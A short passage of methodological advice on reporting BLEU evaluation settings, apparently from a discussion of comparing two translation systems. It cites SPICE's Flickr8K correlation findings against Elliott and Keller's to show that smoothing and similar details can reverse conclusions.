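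5. **Report the full settings.** These include the program and its version, the highest n-gram order, the tokenizer, the treatment of capitals, the smoothing method, whether the score is pooled or averaged, and the number and origin of the references. Such details can reverse a finding. On Flickr8K captions, *SPICE* reports that BLEU-4 agreed with people much less than BLEU-1 did (a τ of 0.14 against 0.32), while Elliott and Keller had found BLEU-4 ahead, probably because they smoothed it. The company's report should also give both systems' lengths, the result of the human comparison, and the fact that A learned from the same translators who wrote the references.
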